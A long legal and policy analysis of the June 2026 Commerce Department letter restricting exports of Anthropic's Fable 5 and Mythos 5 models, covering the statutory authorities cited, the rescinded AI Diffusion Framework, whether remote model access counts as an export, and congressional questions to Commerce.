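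Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, currently lets BIS inform a company individually but does not specify who must sign the notice or how soon an oral notice must be confirmed. This looks odd, because BIS wrote section 744.22 in the same 2021 rule that put both requirements into a neighbouring section on the activities of Americans. BIS did not comment on the difference, which could be deliberate or a drafting error.

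Lutnick broke no signature rule in section 744.22 by signing the June 12 letter himself. Under the stricter sections, Anthropic could at least have asked whether a Secretary may act in place of the official the rule names. Commerce would have met the two-working-day deadline for written confirmation anyway, because the letter arrived about four hours after the Friday telephone call. The call was probably not a notice of this kind, since by Anthropic's account the government told the company to take its models down and did not mention a licence.

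These formalities guard against officials acting without authority and against later disputes over what someone said on the telephone. They do little about a mistaken judgement, because the provisions on individual notice do not require BIS to set out its evidence, hear the company first or fix an end date. BIS also doesn't seem to have expected such a letter to affect millions of people. When it created section 744.22, it estimated that the whole 2021 rule would lead to at most 40 more licence applications a year.

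Other agencies can take part in the decision to send a letter through the End-User Review Committee. If the committee decides to inform a company privately instead of publishing an entry, its chair drafts the letter for the Deputy Assistant Secretary to sign. These procedures cover letters the committee chooses to send, but do not require every letter to go through it. This supports Kessler's statement to Congress in July that the law did not require interagency review of the June 12 letter.

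| Route | Who decides | Who must agree | Reasons given | Published | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule adding an ECCN | BIS | Other agencies ordinarily review it | Yes, with the draft and the final rule | Yes, before it binds | No limit | Another rule |
| Interim final rule | BIS | Other agencies ordinarily review it | Yes, but answers to comments come later | Yes | No limit | Another rule |
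| 0Y521 category | Commerce | Defense and State | A finding of military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy grounds | Yes | One year, extendable to three, or longer if the head of BIS so finds | Lapses by itself, or the item moves to another ECCN |
| End-use and end-user rules | The exporter judges each sale; BIS handles licence applications | Other agencies ordinarily review the rule | Yes, for the rule | Yes | No limit | Another rule, or a licence for a particular sale |
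| Entity List | End-User Review Committee | A majority to add, all members to remove | The part of the EAR relied on | Yes | No limit | A unanimous vote, or a decision higher up |
| Is-informed letter | Usually the Deputy Assistant Secretary; Lutnick in June 2026 | Nobody, according to Kessler | The type of risk | No | No limit | Another letter, or a published rule that replaces it |

### What happened with chips

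Most experience with letters comes from semiconductors. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede broader public restrictions.

In 2022, for example, BIS's letters to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, worked as a stopgap for a short time before BIS issued a rule. BIS told the company that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China. Because the restriction named particular products, competitors could only guess how powerful a chip had to be before BIS would object. The rule, issued in October 2022, described the advanced chips it covered and computers containing them, so any chipmaker could measure its products against the description and comment on it.

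Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to fall within the published limits, but in April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence for the chip anyway. The government may have had good grounds, because a threshold is only an estimate of where the danger begins and chip designers try to get as much performance as possible under it. But Nvidia had followed the public standard, and a private notice overrode it. Other chipmakers could reasonably conclude that complying with the published rule would not protect them either.

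The June 12 letter resembles the H20 notice more than it does the 2022 letters, since BIS was not enforcing any standard that Anthropic could have broken. It was also much broader than any of those chip letters, which restricted hardware sales to particular countries. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including those in the United States, and Just Security and Mayer Brown both regard that breadth as unprecedented. Commerce also withdrew the restriction without first publishing a general threshold for other models, so it never took the step that made the 2022 letters fairer to rivals.

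### The arguments over letters

Speed is a stronger argument for letters than it first appears. Foreign buyers can learn from a proposed rule what they will soon be unable to get, and they can stockpile it during the comment period. With chips, they could build up large stocks of the product the rule was meant to keep from them. A model is harder to hoard if the developer keeps the weights, but a customer who expects to lose access can still use the remaining time to find weaknesses in software, and will still have those findings after the account is closed.

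Secrecy matters most when BIS has information about a buyer. Suppose officials learn that a small electronics distributor is buying for a company on the Entity List. Listing the distributor would reveal what they know, and its owners could set up a new one. Officials can instead stop the sale by writing privately to the exporter, and the owners may not know why. BIS added its power to send letters about front companies in 2021 with cases like this in mind. Such letters also protect whoever supplied the information.

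This reasoning fits the June case badly. The restriction became public the same evening because Anthropic had to tell its users why two models were no longer available. Nvidia likewise disclosed its notices to investors. Confidentiality can protect the evidence behind such a letter, and that may sometimes be worthwhile, but it can hardly hide the restriction itself when a well-known company receives the letter for a well-known product.

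The main argument against letters is that they treat rivals differently. If a second developer sells a model with the same abilities, its customers can keep using it and attackers can switch to it, so the first company loses business while the public gains little safety. Commerce can also write to the second company once it has evidence, but it then decides the order in which competitors lose their markets. Just Security notes that some observers already suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, given the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

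Under several of the part 744 rules, a company that has received no notice must still comply with the general prohibition if it knows enough about the buyer to trigger it. A cautious developer that reads about a competitor's letter may therefore hold back a product that the government would have allowed.

Just Security asked Commerce to publish guidance on the threat, what would remove it and whether other models were likely to have the same problem. It also thought that Commerce might have no option except one-off private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. That seems too pessimistic, because the temporary category lets BIS publish a narrow control with an expiry date if Defense and State agree. BIS has used it for AI software before. If the two departments agreed that a model was dangerous, a letter could cover the days it took to prepare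 an entry, and the entry could then replace the letter. The main obstacle is remote access, which would be just as much of a problem for a letter. Whether to do this would be up to BIS, because the part 744 provisions on individual notice set no deadline for turning a letter into a rule.

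## What became of the AI Diffusion Framework?

BIS has tried only once to control the most advanced AI models by published criteria, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Most of it dealt with chips. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and most countries could have received only a fixed amount of computing power. A shorter part dealt with model weights. BIS never enforced either part, but the text stayed in the regulations for 22 months and was still there when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

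### Which models it covered

BIS gave these weights a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, which covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations (single steps of arithmetic). Officials used computation as a stand-in for capability because a model of a given design generally performs better the more computation goes into training it. They accepted that a better measure might turn up. They set the line at 10^26 because a lower one would have achieved little, since weights below it were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

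BIS left out models whose weights anyone can download. It knew of none above the threshold, and it thought that for the time being the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training them took less computation than a developer would need to match the best downloadable model. People have little reason to steal a model weaker than one they can get for free. This exemption would have raised the threshold whenever somebody published a strong enough model.

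Suppose a Californian developer trains a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, which is further training for particular skills. BIS counted fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing data, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the 10^26 threshold. The developer could have known this before training began, because developers set their computing budgets in advance.

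It would then have to check the exemption. If matching the best downloadable model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the developer's model would be exempt, but if it would take only 9 × 10^25, a licence requirement would apply. This step is much harder than adding up the operations in a training run, because the developer must estimate how many it would take to train a model that scores as well on a set of common benchmarks. BIS let developers judge this themselves, using guidance on its website or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. A developer who wanted more certainty could ask BIS for a classification.

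A start-up that downloaded published weights and trained them further had a separate allowance of 2 × 10^25 additional operations or a quarter of the figure for matching the best downloadable model, whichever was higher. On the first estimate above, that comes to 3.75 × 10^25.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that other models could find the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. The 2025 exemption had given developers a published test for such arguments. Anthropic might still have lost under that test, because BIS compared general ability and considered only published models, while Anthropic's evidence covered one narrow task and included closed competitors. Officials also could not have used a count of operations to determine whether a model's safeguards worked, which the Amazon finding had called into question.

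### Where the weights could go

BIS required a licence to send covered weights to any country, with large exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partners such as the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It treated the rest of the world, including allies like Poland and Israel, much more strictly.

| Recipient | What the 2025 rule required |
|---|---|
| A company based in a partner country or the United States, storing the weights at a sufficiently secure site outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China | No licence |
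| A company based in a partner country, storing them there at a less secure site | A licence, which BIS would presume to grant |
| A company based anywhere else | A licence, which BIS would presume to refuse |
| A permanent foreign employee of a company based in a partner country or the United States | No licence |
| A customer using the model over the internet | No new requirement |
| Anyone downloading published weights | No licence |

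The security standards required each site to have a yearly outside audit, a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and no windows in the server area. BIS also applied the same rules to the weights of closed models above the threshold that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled American chips.

BIS was less clear about how it would treat licence applications. In one passage of its explanation, it said it would presume refusal for every application involving these weights, and in another it said it would presume approval for partner countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the operative text in a database of AI laws, includes the presumption of refusal for companies based outside the partner countries but no presumption of approval for those inside. A British company would probably have got its licence, but it would have had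 to rely on one of two conflicting passages in the explanation.

The last rows of the table show how far Commerce departed from this approach in June 2026. BIS had decided that foreigners could keep using the most advanced models over the internet, and that American developers' permanent foreign staff could work with the weights. Lutnick's letter required a licence for both groups, or at least Anthropic had to read it that way. The 2025 exemptions applied only to the licence requirement for 4E091, so they did not protect Anthropic from a separate requirement, but they were the government's only published position on who should have access to such models.

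### How BIS introduced the rule

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But BIS did not require anyone to comply until 15 May, and it postponed the security standards until January 2026. It said companies needed time to learn the rule and comment on it, and cited ECRA's instruction that controls be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

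The comment period also ended on 15 May, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not have answered a late objection before the duty to comply began. BIS had received 67 comments by mid-May. The process gave exporters less opportunity to object than a proposed rule would have, but they had four months to prepare and 41 pages to respond to, a dozen of which set out background and reasons.

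### The press release of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, accurately reported that Commerce had "initiated a rescission", that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and that a formal notice and a replacement would follow. Commerce issued the formal notice 18 months later.

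In the meantime BIS gave mixed signals about how much of the framework it would remove. Its entry in the government's regulatory agenda was titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the description underneath said that BIS intended to "rescind portions" of it. A developer could not tell from this whether BIS would remove the control on model weights.

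BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft withdrawn the same day, almost certainly the same rule, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. If they are the same, Commerce had come close to replacing the Biden rule with something resembling its most criticised feature. An official said discussions of the draft had been preliminary.

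Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to send it to Congress and GAO before it could take effect, and Congress could then vote to cancel it. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process, and that telling its own officials what to enforce was an internal matter.

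GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, agreed with Commerce that the rescission was still only a plan, and concluded that the Diffusion Framework therefore "remains legally in effect". But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the framework was a rule that Commerce should have submitted, because it was final, applied to every exporter and changed what they had to do in practice. GAO distinguished this from cases in which an agency merely sets priorities or delays penalties. For example, student borrowers still owed the money when the Education Department gave them a year's grace, whereas Commerce was acting as though exporters no longer had to comply with the framework. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The law firm Pillsbury noted afterwards that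 BIS had not submitted the press release and had not indicated whether it would.

### When the rule actually ended

BIS removed the framework from the regulations on 19 November 2026 through its rule on remote access to chips, whose summary lists the removal last. BIS described this as formalising the rescission it had announced in May 2025. Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule restores the earlier chip licence requirements for certain groups of countries and adds five more countries. The rule's summary contains no replacement for the framework's provisions on model weights. When BIS (2026) publicised the rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it and did not mention the framework.

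Reference works disagree about the rule's history, and some are wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Commerce rescinded Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), an entry in a policy tracker, marks the rule as revoked on 12 May 2025. AGORA lists it as proposed in January 2025, though it was never a proposal. Accounts in which the rule ended as soon as President Trump took office are also wrong, whether the end is dated from Commerce's announcement, almost four months into his presidency, or from BIS's deletion of the text, almost 22 months into it. Commerce caused some of the confusion by publishing its May press release in two versions, a web page saying that it had "announced" a rescission and a PDF, dated a day earlier, saying that it had "initiated" one.

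### Fair notice when a rule ends by press release

The press release was good news for most exporters, and people rarely complain of unfair notice when a government lifts a burden. Companies that were about to spend money on licence applications and guards learned in time that they did not need to.

But a promise not to enforce a rule protects developers less than repeal would. A developer who sent covered weights to a Brazilian partner in late 2025 would have broken a regulation still in force, relying on a statement that the same officials could withdraw or their successors could ignore. By GAO's reasoning, the developer's position was even less secure, because Commerce had never taken the step needed for its non-enforcement policy to take effect. A court would probably be reluctant to punish someone who had trusted an official announcement, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely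 on that when export violations can carry prison sentences.

The framework also contained permissions. One exception let exporters ship modest quantities of chips each year without a licence to most countries, including some for which they had previously needed one. Under a policy of non-enforcement, officials can decline to punish a breach, but it is less clear whether exporters may still use an exception that those officials have disowned. GAO thought that both the framework's rights and its obligations had stopped working in practice.

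Commerce could have avoided most of this with a short rule postponing the compliance date or deleting the weights entry. Commerce would not have had to propose the rule first. The rule would still have needed review within the government, and two days was too little time for that, but the review does not explain a delay of 18 months. By leaving the text in place, Commerce also did not have to explain in a formal document why a control its own experts had supported months earlier was no longer necessary.

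Congress also has less say when agencies impose restrictions by letter. The Congressional Review Act does not cover rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules addressed to an identified entity and based on its circumstances. The June 12 letter seems to fit that description. If so, Commerce did not have to notify Congress when it restricted one company's models, although it did have to when it stopped enforcing a rule against everyone.

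### Were letters the only tool left?

The framework was still law on 12 June 2026, so the dates don't support the conclusion that Commerce wrote to Anthropic that month because it had thrown away its only general rule on models. Commerce could have announced that it would start enforcing the framework. That would have been harsh on companies that had relied on the press release, but no harsher than a letter with immediate effect.

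Even if BIS had enforced the 2025 framework from the start, it would also have done little to help Commerce officials take Fable 5 offline. Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the model's weights to some foreign companies, but it could have kept serving foreign customers over the internet, and its permanent foreign staff could have kept working.

A new interim final rule or a temporary listing would have taken longer than a letter, so a letter was probably the only practical way to act within hours. That would have been true with or without the framework.

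Dropping the framework had a larger effect on what Commerce could do after the first day. BIS had a published definition of an advanced model, a procedure for asking whether a particular model met it, and 67 comments on the whole scheme. In the 13 months between the press release and the letter, it could have revised the definition to account for cyber capabilities, or asked for comments on whether to cover remote access. The only replacement it is known to have drafted in that time seems to have been about chips. So when the June emergency came, Commerce had no current standard for models that it could apply to Anthropic's competitors or that Anthropic could cite in its defence.

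## Did the June 2026 letter stay within the law it cited?

Without a published standard for models, Lutnick had to rest the June 12 letter on more general powers. He cited section 4817 of ECRA, which concerns emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Each includes a power to notify a single company, so either could support the letter on its own. But both cover only exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. If using a model over the internet involves none of these, neither provision supports the part of the letter that shut customers out. No court has decided how far either provision reaches in a case like this.

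### Emerging technology under section 4817

Subsection (a) of section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

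Subsection (b)(1) directs the Secretary of Commerce to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly approved letters to one company, so that part of Commerce's position is secure.

The problem is the word "identified", because on a natural reading an interim control is one way of controlling a technology that the agencies have already identified together. The law firm Akin Gump read the statute in much the same way a month after it passed, before anyone had a stake in Fable 5. Its *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described a regular interagency process to identify such technologies and add them to the controls.

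Commerce could argue that a control is hardly "interim" if it has to wait for public comments, but a letter could still fill the gap between the agencies identifying a technology and BIS issuing a regulation, which can take months. A better argument is that Congress did not say when the comment period must come. The agencies might identify a technology in a week, let Commerce send a letter, and take comments afterwards, as BIS does with interim final rules, but they would still have to identify the technology. ECRA's exemption from the APA's comment procedure does not help Commerce, because section 4817 of ECRA separately requires a comment period.

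Commerce would have a good defence if the agencies had earlier identified a category that included these models. The nearest public candidate is the control-list entry for model weights, which other agencies could review and the public could comment on. Even if that entry counts as an identification under section 4817, it covered weights but not foreign customers' remote use of the models.

Section 4817 also lets the Secretary set how strict a control should be "in coordination with" Defense, State and other agencies, but he must take into account the lists of countries to which exports are restricted and the likely users of the technology. A requirement that treated Britain like Russia doesn't seem to reflect either factor. But the law only requires him to consider these factors, and Lutnick could say that he had considered both and still wanted a worldwide rule.

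The missing identification is the strongest textual argument against the letter, but it would not be enough if section 744.22 independently supported the letter.

### Military intelligence and every foreign national

Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" or transfers of anything within the scope of the Export Administration Regulations. It may do so only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence end use or end user connected with certain countries. BIS names organisations in ten of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela.

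A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The term "end use" is narrower and means building, running or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organisation. A risk of diversion to an end user is enough, which weakens Harvard Law Review's objection that Lutnick had not explained which end uses the models made possible. If GRU officers could use Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in a foreign power company's software, Commerce would not also have to show an end use, such as repairing a missile. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported cyber abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis in the public record.

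The definition excludes civilian spy agencies, which BIS covers in a neighbouring section. Section 744.22 would therefore apply to a concern about a China-linked group with access to Mythos only if the group might pass the model to the Chinese military.

Extending the restriction from these organisations to every foreign national is much harder to justify. Commerce's best argument relies on the words "wherever located", which BIS applied to the military-intelligence users themselves. "Diversion" also covers an item that goes to an innocent buyer first. A GRU officer can open an account in Lisbon under a false name, and if Anthropic could not tell the officer from a Portuguese student, Commerce could say that every anonymous account carried the risk. This is a serious argument for restricting Fable 5, because Anthropic had released it to the public.

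The argument is weak for people Anthropic knew. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, and Anthropic's foreign engineers were its own employees. Section 744.22(b) requires a link between the risk and the "specific exports" that need a licence. Lutnick gave no reason to think a Canadian engineer in San Francisco might pass the model to the GRU.

The application procedure shows how poorly the section fits. An applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS presumes it will refuse the application. If Anthropic had applied to serve a British hospital, it would have had no such use or user to report, and BIS would still have presumed refusal.

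Commerce took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff and the listed organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. Officials may have needed that time to check the organisations, but learning that Anthropic employed foreigners should have taken little time. Section 744.22 probably supports a restriction on unidentified users outside the listed countries, but it gives little support for one on every foreign person, and Commerce has no precedent to cite.

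### Is using a model over the internet an export?

According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick described the restricted exports as "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Ordinary use doesn't fit either description easily. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, by the political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026), explains that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

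For foreigners inside the United States, the answer depends on what "release" means, because the deemed-export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user types a request and reads an answer, and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. This seems right, even if a user can make a fair guess at how the model works.

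The deemed export rule excludes object code, which adds to the problem. If Commerce treats the model as software, the version that runs on Anthropic's servers is closer to object code than to source code, and giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Commerce would do better to treat the weights as technology, as BIS did in 2025 when it listed them under 4E091 (the E marks technology on the control list). But then Commerce has to show that the foreigner received the technology. Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights probably do, but customers do not.

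So the letter has a different problem with each group. There probably was an export to the foreign engineers, but no stated risk of diversion. Diversion was a plausible risk with anonymous foreign subscribers, though their use may not have involved an export.

BIS's past advice favours the subscribers. Mayer Brown cites a 2011 opinion in addition to those of 2009 and 2014, and says that companies have relied widely on all three and that they are still on BIS's website. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS did not consider hosting software for foreign users an export as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

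An advisory opinion does not stop an agency from changing its position, and BIS wrote these before anyone sold access to models like Fable 5. They are still good evidence of how the agency interpreted "export" for 17 years.

BIS could have announced a different view in November 2026, when it issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. It attached the licence requirement to the chips instead of simply declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Morrison Foerster explains that even a data-centre owner who already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale, because the new use counts as a transfer of the chips. Wiley concluded that the rule considerably narrows the old position but does not overturn it on its face. The rule came five months after the letter and concerns chips, so it doesn't settle anything about models, but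 its form would be odd if officials were confident that remote use was already an export.

### Published and informational material

Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7, the exemption for published software and technology. The exemption fits downloadable models much better than Anthropic's. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, so it was public in an ordinary sense, but none of them could obtain a copy, and Anthropic blocked access from China. Mythos 5 was never public.

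The publication exemption could still weaken Commerce's case. To win on remote access, Commerce would have to argue that letting someone use the model releases the model to them. By that reasoning, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to almost anyone who wanted an account, which begins to look like publication. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms and country blocks kept access restricted. That reply is probably good enough, so the exemption is a weak defence on its own.

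Another exception has a firmer basis in the statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, contains the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials", roughly books, films and similar works, from sanctions. In section 4817, Congress barred the Secretary from using the emerging-technology power to control anything described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment, although the EAR itself has no such limit, as Harvard Law Review notes. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials.

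If a court agreed, Commerce could not use section 4817, whatever the agencies had identified. A serious objection is that the exception in the sanctions rules is for material that already exists, and a model generates its answer only after the customer asks. The exception in section 4817 also would not apply to a restriction that rested on section 744.22 alone.

Commerce could also cite sanctions law, but the comparison does little to show that ECRA covers services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some remote use of American computers, because they cover certain "cloud-based services". But the Treasury acts under IEEPA, in which Congress gave the President power over "transactions", a wider word than "export". IEEPA therefore shows only that Congress can write a law that covers services.

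### The case for Commerce

Some lawyers sympathized with Commerce. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless called the government's case "persuasive." In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, she pointed out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, she wrote, the conservative course was to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Rozenshtein also thought the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious.

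Commerce can best show that customers received an export by pointing to the model's answers. ECRA's definition of technology includes information "necessary" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gives a user abroad instructions for building a controlled intrusion tool, the instructions have left the country even though the weights have not. This theory avoids the argument over "release". It is also consistent with the advisory opinions, because BIS never said that remote delivery alone allowed a customer to receive controlled technology.

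Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter. He restricted the models by name and, as Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both noted, did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone to develop or use. The EAR also use "required" where Congress used "necessary", which may be a stricter test. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with controlled items. A Brazilian student who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay receives no technology in the legal sense, so a control based on outputs would ordinarily not apply to her.

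To restrict her as well, Commerce must also argue that the safeguards Anthropic relied on to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones do not work. If they do not, any foreign account may receive controlled technology, and Anthropic cannot know in advance which one. The only safe course would then be to stop all foreign access until the company repaired the safeguards. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the ban on such "prophylactic grounds". Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new safeguard, which partly supports this argument.

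The strength of this argument depends on how unreliable the filters were and how unreliable they would have to be to justify a ban. All filters fail sometimes. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Reddie thought that a demand for perfect technical control might be incompatible with having useful models. Without a published threshold, Commerce would have to prove that this failure was bad enough, and the public evidence so far does not prove it. The filter argument also doesn't cover Mythos 5, where Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users.

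Harvard Law Review also raised the legal objection that a dangerous answer does not exist until someone requests it, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. This objection works against a claim that the ban covered only actual exports. It is weaker against section 744.22(b), which allows BIS to act on a risk. But the risk in that section is that an export will end up with military intelligence, so Commerce still needs an export.

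Commerce might also argue that access to a model may amount to a transfer of it if enough access lets a rival copy what the model can do. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

One reply is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though people can, with effort, reverse-engineer source code from it. This reply covers only foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. A broader objection is that distillation takes a great many questions and gives the copier a new set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original. Commerce could cite distillation to justify limiting how much one customer may ask, or checking customers who behave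 like a rival laboratory, but it is a weak reason to stop a subscriber who asks ten questions a week.

Commerce has not withdrawn its theory. Lutnick included deemed exports in the partial exemption of 26 June. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". He lifted the requirement without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose it.

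### The Remote Access Security Act

If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would no longer have to argue that remote use is an export, because the bill would add remote access to ECRA as a separate activity the government can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. A foreigner in Chicago who uses a model on a server in Virginia would fall within the bill's definition, so Commerce would not need the deemed-export rule to cover her.

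Four senators from both parties (McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons) introduced a companion bill in December 2025. After the House voted in January, its bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, still showed it there in August.

Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators think BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because only one chamber has voted and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they give the interpretation of the agency that administers the law.

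The details of the bill help the challengers a little more. Section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA contains a general power to inform people individually that they need a licence to export. The bill would add "or remotely access (including the provision thereof)" to that paragraph, so its drafters evidently did not think the present wording covered remote access.

Developers who dislike the June letter would gain little from the bill, which would give Commerce clear power to send such letters about remote use. The Secretary would have to find a serious risk and keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but a letter to one company may not count as a regulation, and the committees would have no veto. The bill would not give the company a hearing or a right to reasons. It would also leave section 4817 unamended, so the emerging-technology power would still cover only exports,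 re-exports and transfers.

### Twelve questions from the House

On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick to explain the letter by 26 June. Their questions, in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), closely match the gaps in the legal case. However, one question cited the wrong paragraph, which would have made it easy for Commerce to avoid answering. It asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B), but that process is in subsection (a), and (b)(2)(B) deals with how strict a control should be.

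Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of the same points at a House budget hearing in July, and other answers have come from the letters and press reports.

| What the four members asked | Public answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Did Commerce act under section 744.22(b), and on what other authority? | Lutnick cited sections 744.22(b) and 4817(b)(1) |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and public notice process first, and if not, why not? | Kessler said that the letter had no interagency review and needed none |
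| 3. What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | None in the letter; Kessler referred to an evaluation of the risks |
| 4. What technical tests did it rely on, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI |
| 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them all alike? | No published results; Anthropic says that several weaker models matched the demonstration |
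| 6. When and how did officials first raise their concerns? | By telephone on 12 June, according to Anthropic's side |
| 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary fix, with the facts and a chance to respond? | The two sides disagree |
| 8. What would lead Commerce to rescind the requirement? | No published criteria; it acted after new safeguards and commitments |
| 9. What criteria and timetable applied to restoring public access? | No published criteria; the controls lasted 18 days |
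| 10. What criteria and timetable applied to a licence? | Section 744.22 has a presumption of refusal |
| 11. Who decides? | Lutnick signed the letters |
| 12. Would other developers get letters, or would there be a general rule? | Kessler expected more rules on model releases, with no date |

Asked about interagency review, Kessler said that State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not formally approve is-informed letters, S&P Global reported. He appears to be right about letters under section 744.22, which does not require another department's consent. He did not address whether several departments had identified the technology before anyone sent a letter, which is the question under section 4817. His testimony does not mention an earlier identification, but it does not rule one out.

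He told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns, and said Commerce had relied on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to another part of the department. The law does not require BIS to do the testing itself. But section 744.22 requires a risk involving military intelligence in particular countries, which is narrower than the risk that a model will spread.

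Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary programme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That may work as a deterrent, but it is a poor legal justification for a letter, because refusing to join a voluntary programme does not show that a developer's model is likely to reach the GRU.

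## Can a developer or its customers challenge an export control in court?

A company that thinks Commerce has exceeded its powers can sue, but most of the usual legal options are unavailable because Congress wrote ECRA so that judges would rarely second-guess export decisions. The company can still appeal within BIS, bring a constitutional or ultra vires claim, or get a hearing once Commerce has accused it of a violation. One Anthropic customer sued over the June 12 letter and dropped its case after Commerce lifted the controls.

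### What section 4821 removes

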